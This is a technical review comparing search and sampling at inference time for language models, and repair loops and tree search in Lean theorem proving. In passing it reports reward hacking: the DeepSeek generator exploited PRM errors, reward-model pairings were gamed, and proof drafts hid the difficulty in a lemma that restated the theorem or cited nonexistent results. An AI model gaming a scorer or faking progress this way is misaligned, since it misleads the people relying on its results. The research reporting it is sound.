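If we draw n candidates independently and pick the one with the highest score, the pick is right with probability r(highest score), because the other candidates' scores give no further information about it. Drawing one more candidate either raises the highest score or leaves it unchanged. Since r rises with the score, the chance that the pick is right never falls as n grows.

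Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same conclusion for large n. If the scores of right and wrong answers have equal variances and right answers have a higher mean, the accuracy of best-of-N tends to 100%. The proof doesn't require Gaussian scores, only a likelihood ratio that rises with the score. For other scorers, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that accuracy tends to the share of right candidates among those at the very top of the score range.

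Dalal and colleagues get a different result because they fix the number of right candidates at one. Every candidate they add is therefore wrong, and the accuracy of even a choice made without scores falls as 1/n. The table sets D and s to 1, for which their limit is 2.6 candidates. In the fourth and fifth columns, each candidate is right 20% of the time.

| Candidates | One right, random choice | One right, highest score | 20% right, equal noise, highest score | 20% right, noisier wrong candidates, highest score |
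|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 28% | 27% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 38% | 31% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 56% | 29% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 74% | 17% |

When one of 16 candidates is right, it gets the highest score 26% of the time. That is lower than the 76% for two candidates, but four times the rate of choosing at random. With the same scorer and 100 independent draws, accuracy rises from 20% to 74%, even though 100 candidates is far beyond the supposed limit.

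Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a single right candidate is the hardest case, and they describe their limit as a lower bound on the safe width. Widening the search past this limit may therefore still improve performance, so their conclusion that it degrades performance does not follow.

The same argument applies to a beam that keeps several prefixes. With more candidates, the score needed to stay in the beam rises, and candidates above a higher cut-off are more often right. So under equal noise, the chance that the beam keeps at least one right candidate never falls either. In the first-step test by Yu and colleagues, all the first steps were independent draws from the same prompt. By this argument, where drawing more of them made the selection worse, the highest scores cannot have gone reliably to the steps most likely to be right.

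### What real harm requires

A wider search can do harm when the scores of wrong candidates vary more than those of right ones. In the last column of the table, the mean scores are unchanged, but the standard deviation for wrong candidates is raised from 1 to 1.5. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy rises to 31% and then falls, and with 100 candidates it is below the 20% of a single draw. Right candidates still score higher on average, so choosing among a few improves accuracy. With many candidates, the top score is far above average, and scores that high come mostly from wrong candidates.

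Yano and colleagues give an approximate turning point for this case, where the best wrong score catches up with the best right one:

n = exp(D² / 2(difference between the two standard deviations)²)

For the example in the table, the turning point is about 7 candidates, which fits the peak between 4 and 16. When the two standard deviations are equal, there is no finite turning point. Dalal and colleagues' formula has the same form, but uses the noise itself instead of the difference in noise.

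Yano and colleagues tested reward models on the chains that Brown and colleagues had collected, 10,000 for each pairing of a problem and a model. In about 71% of the pairings, right chains had the higher mean score and wrong chains the larger variance, which is the harmful combination. Average accuracy still kept rising as the number of chains grew. With a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% with 32 chains to 39.5% with 8,192. On the pairings they classed as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. The harmful combination was therefore common, but in these data it rarely lowered accuracy early enough to outweigh the gains on other problems.

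A wider search can also do harm when the scorer systematically prefers certain errors, even if its scores have no random noise. The larger the candidate set, the more likely it is to contain such an error. If one proposal in 50 is wrong but gets the scorer's highest rating, a set of six contains at least one such proposal 11% of the time, and a set of 64 does 73% of the time. Using other scorers may not help, because they can share the preference. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH500 were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

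Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) found harm of this kind in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. Their generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and their PRM was trained mostly on mathematics. As they raised the beam width and the number of proposals per prefix together from 1 to 8, beam search stayed competitive on MATH, but its accuracy began to fall at around 3 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and at around 5 on a set of olympiad problems. These results come from only 100 questions per benchmark.

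In their larger test, Fadeeva and colleagues used a beam of width 5 and five proposals per prefix. Ranking by step correctness raised accuracy on MATH from 70.6% with a single chain to 77.4%. On ScienceQA it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 44.8%, even though the search generated far more text. They point out that steps that only restate the problem can score highly for correctness. A search with more proposals per prefix is more likely to find such a step each time.

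Most of that loss came from returning the highest-scoring chain at the end. When Fadeeva and colleagues instead took a majority vote over the five finished chains, accuracy on ScienceQA rose from 44.8% to 62.1%. The search had found useful chains, but the score that guided it was a poor way to choose among them. Changing the heuristic to rank prefixes by their estimated chance of success also helped, raising accuracy to 64.8% without a vote.

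Early pruning also does harm that best-of-N avoids. If a scorer underrates the right opening on a fifth of problems and the beam drops it, search can find a correct answer on at most 80% of problems, however many proposals it draws later. Best-of-N keeps every chain to the end, including those that start with the right opening, so it can pass 80%. This could explain why Yu and colleagues found that search leads when few chains are available and falls behind when there are more.

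### The link with reward over-optimisation

Researchers who train language models on human preferences had studied the same problem earlier, calling it over-optimisation. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then select or train for high predicted reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model so they could measure the true reward exactly. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements and optimised against those using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

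*Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, describes the resulting curves for best-of-N. The proxy reward keeps rising as N grows, while the gold reward flattens and then falls. By the proof above, a fall in true quality means that the proxy's highest scores no longer go to the best answers. Gao and colleagues also found that larger generators gained less from optimisation but were over-optimised to a similar extent, so a larger generator did not remove the problem.

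Training the proxy on more data postpones the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-N reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data.

Beam search optimises against its heuristic at every step, so it has more chances than best-of-N to over-optimise. But the reward studies measured the quality of whole answers, so their turning points do not carry over directly to scores for single steps.

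### When the rule for spending the budget is at fault

A larger search can also lose accuracy because of how it distributes its computation. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) studied the tree search that Wan and colleagues had adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. In this form of MCTS, a value model rates each new prefix, and the choice of branch also depends on the probability the language model assigns to each step. After a set number of rounds, the search picks the next step mainly by visit count and continues from there.

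Ugadiarov and colleagues tested larger search budgets on GSM8K and the Game of 24 with Llama-2-7B, which they had trained on both tasks. As the budget grew, the accuracy of the AlphaZero-style search first rose and then fell. When the search gave a wrong answer, a few steps in its tree had received most of the visits. A step that gets a good rating early attracts more visits, and the final choice favors the most visited step, so a larger budget can reinforce an early mistake instead of correcting it.

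Their replacement, ReSCALE, keeps the language model and the value model but changes how the search chooses the next step:

1. Add random noise to the log-probabilities of the proposed steps and keep those with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling steps without repeats.
2. Divide the budget equally into rounds, and within each round give every remaining step the same number of simulations.
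3. After each round, drop the worse half, judged by the noisy log-probability plus a term for the estimated value.
4. Continue with the one step that is left.

Sequential halving divides each round's simulations equally among the surviving steps, so a step that leads early cannot use up the whole budget. With eight steps and 24 simulations, each step gets one simulation in the first round, the remaining four get two each in the second, and the last two get four each in the third.

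| Task and search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24, ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The figures are averages over several search settings. On GSM8K, when the budget rose from medium (6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem) to large (16,000 to 18,000), the AlphaZero-style search lost 3.1 points, while ReSCALE gained half a point. On the Game of 24, the AlphaZero-style search lost only 1.4 points, about the size of the variation between settings. In a separate test on GSM8K, replacing sequential halving with the old rule lowered ReSCALE's score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

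Both searches used the same value model, so a poor scorer alone can't explain the loss on GSM8K. But the larger budgets combined more simulations with wider and deeper trees, so the experiment can't show which change caused the loss. ReSCALE also gained very little from more than doubling its tokens.

Best-of-32, with the value model as its final scorer, reached 53.4% on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens. The AlphaZero-style search did no better with about five times as many. On the Game of 24, where a correct move often brings the solution no closer, both searches were about 30 points ahead of best-of-32 at their medium and large budgets. Ugadiarov and colleagues did not run best-of-N with as many tokens as their largest searches used.

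## Search against sampling at equal cost

Many reported gains from search come from comparisons with methods that generate far less text. In their survey, Wei and colleagues put typical gains of MCTS over greedy decoding at 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming. The settings they list for mathematics use 16 to 128 rollouts, so much of the gain may come from the extra text. Best-of-N with the same number of tokens is a stronger baseline, though a token count leaves out the scorer's computation. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting such resources separately when they have no common unit.

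### One model on 23 sets of problems

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared best-of-8 with several searches on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to competitions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solution steps, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the same developers scored them.

They define the value of a prefix as 1 if some continuation reaches the right answer with every step valid, and 0 otherwise. A later correction cannot restore the value, because the invalid step stays in the chain. This avoids the problem that almost any prefix could end correctly if the model retracted its mistakes. They then distinguish three scenarios for what the PRM knows about this value:

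- The PRM ranks next steps correctly. A greedy search is then enough, taking the highest-scoring step each time and never going back.
- The PRM is reliable only on finished chains. The search should then finish many chains and return the one with the highest score. Their version of MCTS suits this case because it scores only the ends of its rollouts.
- The PRM's scores for unfinished chains are useful but sometimes wrong. Beam search can then help by keeping a prefix that looks slightly worse now and leads to a better ending. Cinquin and colleagues leave open what the search should maximise in this case.

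Cinquin and colleagues approximate the best possible next step with a rule that keeps drawing steps while the expected improvement in the best score exceeds a fixed penalty per draw. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty were 0.05, the rule would stop at the first step scoring above 0.68, after about three draws on average. The real spread of scores is unknown, so the program estimates it from the steps drawn so far.

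The table gives accuracy averaged over the 23 sets. Coverage with eight chains was 79.8%.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the PRM's score at the last step | 72.7% | 1 |
| Majority vote over eight chains | 71.4% | 1 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Greedy search with the stopping rule | 71.4% | 1.7 |
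| Beam search, width 4, 6 candidates per prefix | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

Neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy, but both used more tokens. Best-of-N could have drawn about 20 chains with the tokens that beam search used, and about 87 with those that MCTS used. Cinquin and colleagues did not run these larger samples, which would have had higher coverage. Sampling would therefore probably have done better with the same number of tokens than the table shows, unless the PRM had chosen badly among the extra chains.

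Greedy search with six candidates was the only search to generate less text than best-of-8, using about as many tokens as five or six complete chains. It did 1.1 points worse and needed scores for about 53 prefixes per problem, compared with eight chains for best-of-8.

Greedy best-first search did badly mainly because it reached a final answer only 52.7% of the time. It can return to any earlier prefix, so a few lucky scores near the root can keep it from finishing a chain. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* describes the same problem, where noisy scores make a tree search switch paths too often. Cinquin and colleagues meant one variant to favour deeper prefixes, but it reached only 48.1%. Its published formula multiplies the score by the number of levels still available, which would favour shallow prefixes instead.

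### Results that the averages hide

A set of multiple-choice science questions lowers the MCTS average considerably. MCTS scored 31.7% on it and best-of-8 scored 74.0%, which looks more like a fault in that run than a weakness of the method. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, though the two still use very different numbers of tokens.

Search also did better on the sets with the lowest accuracy, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 60 problems in total. Best-of-8 solved 9 of them, beam search 14 and MCTS 15. The eight sampled chains contained a correct answer for only 13 problems, so search solved some that best-of-8 would have missed even with a perfect final scorer. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which search has the advantage when a complete chain rarely succeeds. But the pattern did not hold on OlympiadBench, another hard set, where best-of-8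 scored 48.4%, MCTS 47.9% and beam search 46.1%.

The seven-point gap between coverage and best-of-8 accuracy overstates how much a better final scorer could gain, because eight guesses at a multiple-choice question often include the right option. The gap was 18 points on AQuA, which is multiple-choice, and 1.3 points on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weak results of search to the PRM. Its score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a chain, and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of that difference would occur even with a perfect value model, since all chains for a problem have the same chance of success before the first step. The greedy searches are stronger evidence against the PRM, because raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help, as it should have if the PRM ranked steps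 correctly.

The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on the other sets. But on MATH, best-of-8 reached 88.2% and beam search 86.8%, so training the PRM on problems from the same source was not enough to put beam search ahead.

### Beyond a single model pair

All these results come from one generator and one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect other PRMs with the same weaknesses to fail in the same way, but did not test any. Their generator was also strong for its size. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 82.7% on MATH500 with a single chain. In the earlier ten-step example, this corresponds to each step being right 98% of the time. With a 90% chance of choosing correctly from a mixed set, search would reach 90% and best-of-6 93%, so neither has much room to improve.

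Hou and colleagues also compared coverage at equal numbers of generated tokens, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 competition problems. MCTS found correct answers to fewer problems than independent sampling did, and their own method found correct answers to more problems than either. Their method writes several complete chains, then returns to the tokens the model had given the lowest probability and writes new endings from there. It saves tokens by reusing the beginnings and uses no heuristic for correctness. Branching without such a heuristic can therefore raise coverage for the same number of tokens, even where MCTS lowers it.

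### The reports in favour of search

The best-known results in favour of search date from 2024. *Inference Scaling Laws* introduced REBASE, a tree search that divides a fixed number of continuations among the prefixes at each depth according to their PRM scores. With eight continuations to divide between prefixes scoring 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the first might get seven and the second might get one. A temperature controls how unequal the division is. REBASE takes less compute than MCTS because it needs no rollouts to rate a prefix. It was the best strategy at every compute budget in the paper's tests on MATH, which usually used a 7-billion-parameter generator.

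Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, reported that adapting the use of extra computation to each prompt's difficulty was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. Because the gain comes from the adaptive choice, it does not show that search beats sampling on any given problem. They also compared models of different sizes by counting floating-point operations, and found that a small model with extra computation could outperform one 14 times larger, but only on problems where the small model already had some success.

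In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH-500 when it was given extra computation and the best strategy for using it. The best strategy depended heavily on the generator, the process reward model (PRM) and the difficulty of the problem. This result doesn't show that search beats sampling, since extra samples might also have closed the gap.

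A newer result comes from *KARL* (2026), a system built by the data company Databricks. Its generator is an agent, a language model that works in steps, sending queries to a document collection and reading the passages it gets back before giving an answer. Databricks trained one version of the agent for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark where each answer is a single entity that satisfies several conditions. Databricks then trained a 4-billion-parameter value model on the agent's runs to estimate, at each token, the chance that the run would end correctly.

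At every step, the search draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher value. It does this in 17 independent runs, then takes a vote on the answer, weighting each run's vote by its value. This raised accuracy from 59.6% to 70.4%. Databricks also tried something simpler, letting the agent complete several runs independently, then read their final answers and write its own. With 20 runs, a version of KARL trained on two tasks rose from 58.5% to 69.5%.

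The test had 230 questions, so the difference between 70.4% and 69.5% is two questions. Seventeen runs with two candidates per step generate about as much text as 34 ordinary runs, so the search had more text to work with. The two versions of the agent also had different training. Weighting the votes by value worked better than counting them equally, but votes can be weighted without choosing between steps. A test with 34 ordinary runs, a weighted vote and the same value model would separate the two effects, but *KARL* does not include one.

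### What separates the cases

Differences in generator strength may explain most of these results. Search did best on AIME with Qwen2.5-Math, and A*-decoding clearly beat best-of-64 only on the weaker Llama models. Snell and colleagues' condition sets a minimum strength, since a generator that almost never writes a correct step leaves search with almost nothing correct to choose from. Search therefore helps most when correct steps are common but correct complete chains are rare.

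Longer chains can help or hurt search relative to sampling. A longer sampled chain is less likely to be entirely correct, but the search heuristic also has more chances to err. Cinquin and colleagues' correlations suggest that the heuristic's scores are least reliable near the start of a chain, where dropping a good prefix is most harmful.

A scorer's accuracy can also depend on which generator it scores. KARL's value model was trained on runs of the agent it guides, so it estimates that agent's chance of success. This should help, since GPT-5 predicted a small model's success much less accurately than a scorer trained on that model's outcomes. But KARL's search chose between only two candidates at a time, so it depended little on fine distinctions. None of these studies varied the generator, chain length and scorer training separately while holding tokens equal, so the pattern rests on comparisons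 between quite different experiments.

### Search written inside one chain

A model can also search without an outside program by writing an attempt, rejecting it and trying something else in the same chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a model can learn to do this. DeepSeek-AI trained the first version, a large model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems with known answers and rewarded it only for correct final answers in the right format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and explored alternative approaches.

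The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on 2024 competitions and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o chains used about 11,400 tokens, more than DeepSeek-R1, and barely improved GPT-4o's result. On AIME 2024, 64 chains raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while one chain from DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8%. The two models were also trained differently, so this comparison shows that a model trained to reason can use tokens far better, but it does not isolate the effect of putting the tokens in one chain.

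More samples still help such models. With 64 chains, DeepSeek-R1's coverage on AIME 2024 was 90.0%, and majority voting raised its accuracy to 86.7%. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gained more. A 7-billion-parameter one rose from 55.5% with one chain to 83.3% with a vote over 64. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek-R1's voting accuracy was already within one problem of its coverage. To gain much more, a search would have to find answers that the samples missed.

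### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek also tried PRMs and MCTS while developing the model and reported that both were unsuccessful. It gave three reasons for abandoning PRMs. Reasoning in general has no clear definition of a step, and it is hard to label intermediate steps as correct or incorrect, either automatically or by hand at scale. The generator also learned to exploit the PRM's errors during training, and retraining the PRM to prevent this required more computation.

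DeepSeek modeled its MCTS attempt on AlphaZero. A value model guided the search, and DeepSeek trained both the generator and the value model on the answers the search found, then repeated the cycle. To keep the tree manageable, DeepSeek limited the number of continuations for each prefix, but the search then tended to get stuck on locally good paths. It was also hard to train a precise enough value model, so the cycle did not keep improving the generator.

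These failures are more relevant to training than to answering. DeepSeek considered MCTS useful at answer time with a value model trained in advance, and suggested it could complement long reasoning. It also said its failures do not prove that such methods cannot produce good reasoning models.

Steps in long chains of reasoning are harder for an external heuristic to evaluate, because more of them are far from the end and more are false starts that the model later abandons.

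### Keeping track of the tree

Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, compared search inside a chain of thought with search run by an outside program. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on puzzles that involved rearranging blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and playing Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In one version, the model wrote the whole search as text and could see everything it had tried. In the other, a best-first search program called the model to score each possible move, showing it only the current state, the move and the goal.

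Both versions learned first from searches by a program with a hand-written heuristic, and then through reinforcement learning. The reward was 0 for a failed search and, for a successful one, 1 minus a penalty that grew with the search's length but never exceeded 0.5.

Seeing the whole history should help the model, because failures on one branch can inform choices on another. But each line of the written version gave only the move and the resulting state, so when the model went back to an earlier state, the text didn't identify which one. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a third version that numbered each state and began each line with the number of the state it extended. If state 1 leads to state 2 and the next line also begins with state 1, the model has evidently returned to state 1.

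The table gives the share of 1,000 puzzles solved, with the average number of moves tried in brackets.

| Puzzle | Best-first program with the model as heuristic | One chain, plain text | One chain, numbered states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 99.8% (8.56) | 97.3% (8.25) | 100.0% (7.31) |
| Grid | 100.0% (16.99) | 94.9% (14.80) | 100.0% (14.28) |
| Sokoban | 99.1% (64.08) | 85.9% (63.54) | 89.6% (52.82) |

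The plain-text version solved fewer puzzles than the best-first program, although it had more information. In 94% of its failures on the grid, and 71% on Sokoban, the written search contained a path to the goal, but the model copied out a wrong plan. Numbering the states removed all failures on the first two puzzles and lowered the share of copying errors among Sokoban failures to 45%.

The remaining gap on Sokoban arose largely because the best-first program computes the result of each move exactly, while the model has to write it out and can make mistakes. When Kang and colleagues blocked illegal moves, the numbered version solved 98.9% of puzzles with an average of 54.70 moves, nearly matching the program's success rate with about 15% fewer moves.

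The number of moves is an imperfect measure of computation. The program needs a model call for every candidate move, including those it never tries, while a single chain contains every state in full. The experiment also covers only one small model and puzzles with exact rules, for which a conventional program can generate perfect training examples. A larger model might keep track of its attempts without numbering them.

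*TSLM* takes a similar approach, using special tokens to mark branches in the text and training a model on complete search trees, including failed attempts. The model solved every Game of 24 puzzle in the test, while a model that wrote ordinary sequential text solved 17%. On 20 × 20 grids, larger than those in its training data, it reached 91.5%, compared with 42.7% for Tree of Thoughts. A model can evidently learn to search without an outside program on puzzles like these.

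### What systems use in 2026

Companies publish little about what runs behind their products, but *KARL* provides some evidence. The Claude and GPT models that Databricks tested let users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which controls how much computation goes into an answer. For its own system, Databricks preferred parallel runs to a longer single run because users wait less. Running KARL ten times and having the model combine the answers raised its average score over six tasks from 58.9 to 67.5. This matched Claude Opus 4.6 at about 33% lower cost and 47% lower latency. The gains diminished beyond 15 runs.

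Combining answers can produce an answer that no single run gave, which best-of-N and voting cannot do. On a benchmark of questions about internal company notes, the combined answer was better than the answers from all five individual runs in 23.7% of cases. Combining also works for reports and other open-ended answers, where voting does not. Databricks used its value-guided search only on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers are short and easy to compare.

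Sampling also has an advantage in running time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500. One longer chain used fewer tokens than a majority vote over several chains, but voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. In *Breaking the Reward Barrier*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues identify waiting for scores as a main cause of tree search's slowness and try to shorten the wait by exploring branches before their scores arrive.

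Another way to reduce the compute that search needs is to branch less. Li's *Chain-in-Tree* adds a short check before each step and lets the model continue along a single path if branching is unnecessary. In three existing tree searches, this cut generated tokens, model calls and running time by 75% to 85% on GSM8K and MATH-500, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the branching in those searches was therefore unnecessary, which fits the earlier finding that only a few steps in a solution change its chance of success. The savings are relative to the original searches, so they do not show that the modified searches beat sampling.

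Search can also be used in training, where the answers are known and no PRM is needed. Hou and colleagues used their branching method to produce 30 answers per problem with about as many generated tokens as 16 independent chains. They set each step's value to the share of answers below it that were correct, and the training rewarded steps that raised this value. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 41.6% after training on independent chains. The branching method used more computation for the training updates because it had almost twice as many answers to learn from. In the final tests, both models wrote a single chain without search.

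## When the finished answer can be checked exactly

In most of the comparisons so far, the final scorer could pick a wrong answer. When a program can check finished answers exactly, accuracy equals coverage, because the program identifies any correct chain the method produces. Best-of-N benefits most. If one chain in 1,000 is correct, 3,000 draws include at least one correct chain 95% of the time. Tree search benefits less, because checking finished answers does not show which prefix to extend.

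### What a proof checker reveals about an unfinished proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose compiler checks every step of a formal proof. Each step is a tactic, a command that changes the list of goals still to prove. Induction, for example, replaces one goal with two, the base case and the inductive step. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

The compiler rejects illegal tactics immediately, but a legal tactic may make no progress. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that 18% of the otherwise valid tactics in one run of their prover led back to a goal already visited on the same path. The number of open goals is also a poor measure of progress, since a proof with one hard goal left can be further from completion than one with five easy goals.

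Rejecting illegal tactics still helps. Suppose that half of the proposals at each step are right, as in the earlier ten-step example, and that the compiler rejects half of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the remaining proposals are then right, so picking among them at random completes a proof 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% without the compiler. The search still needs a heuristic to avoid the wrong proposals that the compiler accepts.

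The compiler also checks only the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. The Poincaré conjecture was proved in the 2000s, but *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that found a short disproof of a formal version because that version lacked a hypothesis.

### Searching one tactic at a time

BFS-Prover, a system from ByteDance, runs best-first search over tactics. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, rank each unfinished proof of L tactics by

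sum of the tactics' log-probabilities / L^α

With α = 0, the score is the path's plain log-probability, which favors short proofs. Their main test used α = 0.5, which divides the log-probability by the square root of the path's length. For example, four tactics with probability 0.5 each have a total log-probability of −2.77, and a single tactic with probability 0.2 has −1.61, so plain log-probability ranks the single tactic first. With α = 0.5, the longer path's score rises to −1.39, which puts it ahead.

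Probability was a poor guide to which of two reasoning answers is correct, but Xin and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model to make its probabilities a better guide. Over ten rounds, they searched for proofs of about 900,000 statements and trained the model on the tactics in the proofs they found. They then trained it to prefer those tactics to ones that had caused Lean errors at the same point. The exact check also limits the damage from a misleading score, because a probable but wrong path wastes computation and is never accepted as the answer.

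On MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate problems, BFS-Prover proved 65.0% of the test problems with 64 attempts each and 70.8% with 2,048. Making 32 times as many attempts added about six points, with a budget of about 2.5 million model calls per problem. Two earlier provers with trained value models reached 65.9% and 68.4%, but they used different generators, so the comparison doesn't show whether a value model helps.

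AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, uses MCTS with a trained value model. In 2024, it and a geometry program together scored one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Kripner and Straka, whose prover follows the same design, the value model predicts how many more tactics the longest branch of the proof needs. This is close to the remaining distance that h estimates in A*. If the base case of an induction needs two more tactics and the inductive step needs seven, the estimate is seven. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the search then works on the harder goal first, since the proof cannot be finished without it. Every completed proof supplies exact training labels, but only for goals the system has proved.

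NanoProof, trained from scratch with less than one ten-thousandth of the computation used for AlphaProof, proved 50.8% of the MiniF2F problems with 16 attempts per problem. A successor to BFS-Prover reached 86.1%, or 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the proofs. Among systems that write whole proofs, Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 88.1% and Seed-Prover 99.6%. Kripner and Straka do not conclude that tree search is obsolete, because nobody has compared small models that search with large models that write whole proofs at equal computation.

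### Writing whole proofs and repairing them

The main alternative to tree search has the model write a complete draft, compile it, and edit it in response to the errors until it passes. Moalla and colleagues' system h1, from Meta, works this way. The model edits one Lean file, receives the errors and open goals after every edit, and can look up existing theorems. If a submitted proof fails the final check, a language model summarises the attempt and the work continues from the current file with a fresh context. The system uses no tree or trained scorer. The model can change any part of the draft and decides for itself when an approach has failed.

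Results on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an undergraduate competition, show how fast such systems have improved. The first three rows of the table come from the benchmark's January 2026 leaderboard, as reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The NEAR AI row comes from *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026).

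| System | Method | Problems solved | Computation per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABEL | Tree search over tactics | 7 | 596 attempts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Aleph Prover | Specialised proving system | 668 | $68 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | Repair loop | 672 | $17.86 |
| NEAR AI with DeepSeek V4 | Repair loop | 672 | $0.17 |

These systems use very different models, so the table shows the pace of progress more than the effect of search. Comparisons with the same model are more informative. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 problems at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which plans a graph of lemmas and assigns an agent to each one, solved 597 with the same model at an estimated $1.47 each.

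*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) compares tree search and repair directly. The paper's largest agent had solved nine of 353 problems from a collection of open questions by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of these nine. A basic repair loop solved all nine with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none with smaller Gemini models. The result therefore depends on a strong generator as well as on the loop, and AlphaProof used a different, specialised model as its generator.

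Their largest agent added a population of unfinished proofs to the loop and had to decide which ones to develop. Lean only accepts or rejects proofs, so Tsoukalas and colleagues had language models compare the drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. When the agent failed, the top-rated drafts often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Others relied on published results that did not exist. Heuristics for partial answers usually make such misjudgments, and the exact check did not prevent them. The population still helped on some hard problems. On two of the six problems they compared in detail, the largest agent cost between a half and a fifth as much as the simpler ones, while on the rest it was about half as cost-efficient.

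Moalla and colleagues reran five of those problems with the same model. A single long attempt with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time, at a mean cost of $121 per success. The largest agent succeeded 76% of the time, at $317 per success. On a sixth problem, the largest agent succeeded, but all sixteen h1 attempts failed because Lean ran out of time.

Small differences in the loop have a large effect. AxProverBase, another simple loop, rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback instead of editing it. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while h1 solved 69.

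Repair loops with frontier models now lead in formal proof, and tree search over single tactics has fallen well behind. The open question is whether searching over larger pieces of a proof can improve on repair loops.

### Searching over lemmas

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that it can. The system splits a theorem into lemmas and keeps several alternative splits. A language model predicts the dollar cost of proving each open lemma. The cost of a split is the sum of its lemmas' costs, and the cost of a goal is the cost of its cheapest split. The search always works on the partial proof with the lowest predicted remaining cost. This is a version of AO*, a relative of A* for problems that divide into parts.

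The search updates its cost estimates as results come in. Suppose the model predicts that a lemma will cost $0.25, and an attempt shows that it would cost $0.64. If the prediction counts as much as one attempt, the new estimate is their geometric mean, $0.40. The search may then choose a different split.

Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with NEAR AI's single-conversation agent on 80 fairly hard PutnamBench problems. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash with a limit of $3 per problem. LEVER solved 96.3% at an average of $0.95, and the single-conversation agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. These costs assume that both systems reuse stored computation for 90% of their input. At the prices actually paid, the gap was smaller because the single-conversation agent solved 86.3%, while LEVER still solved 96.3% and cost 16% less.

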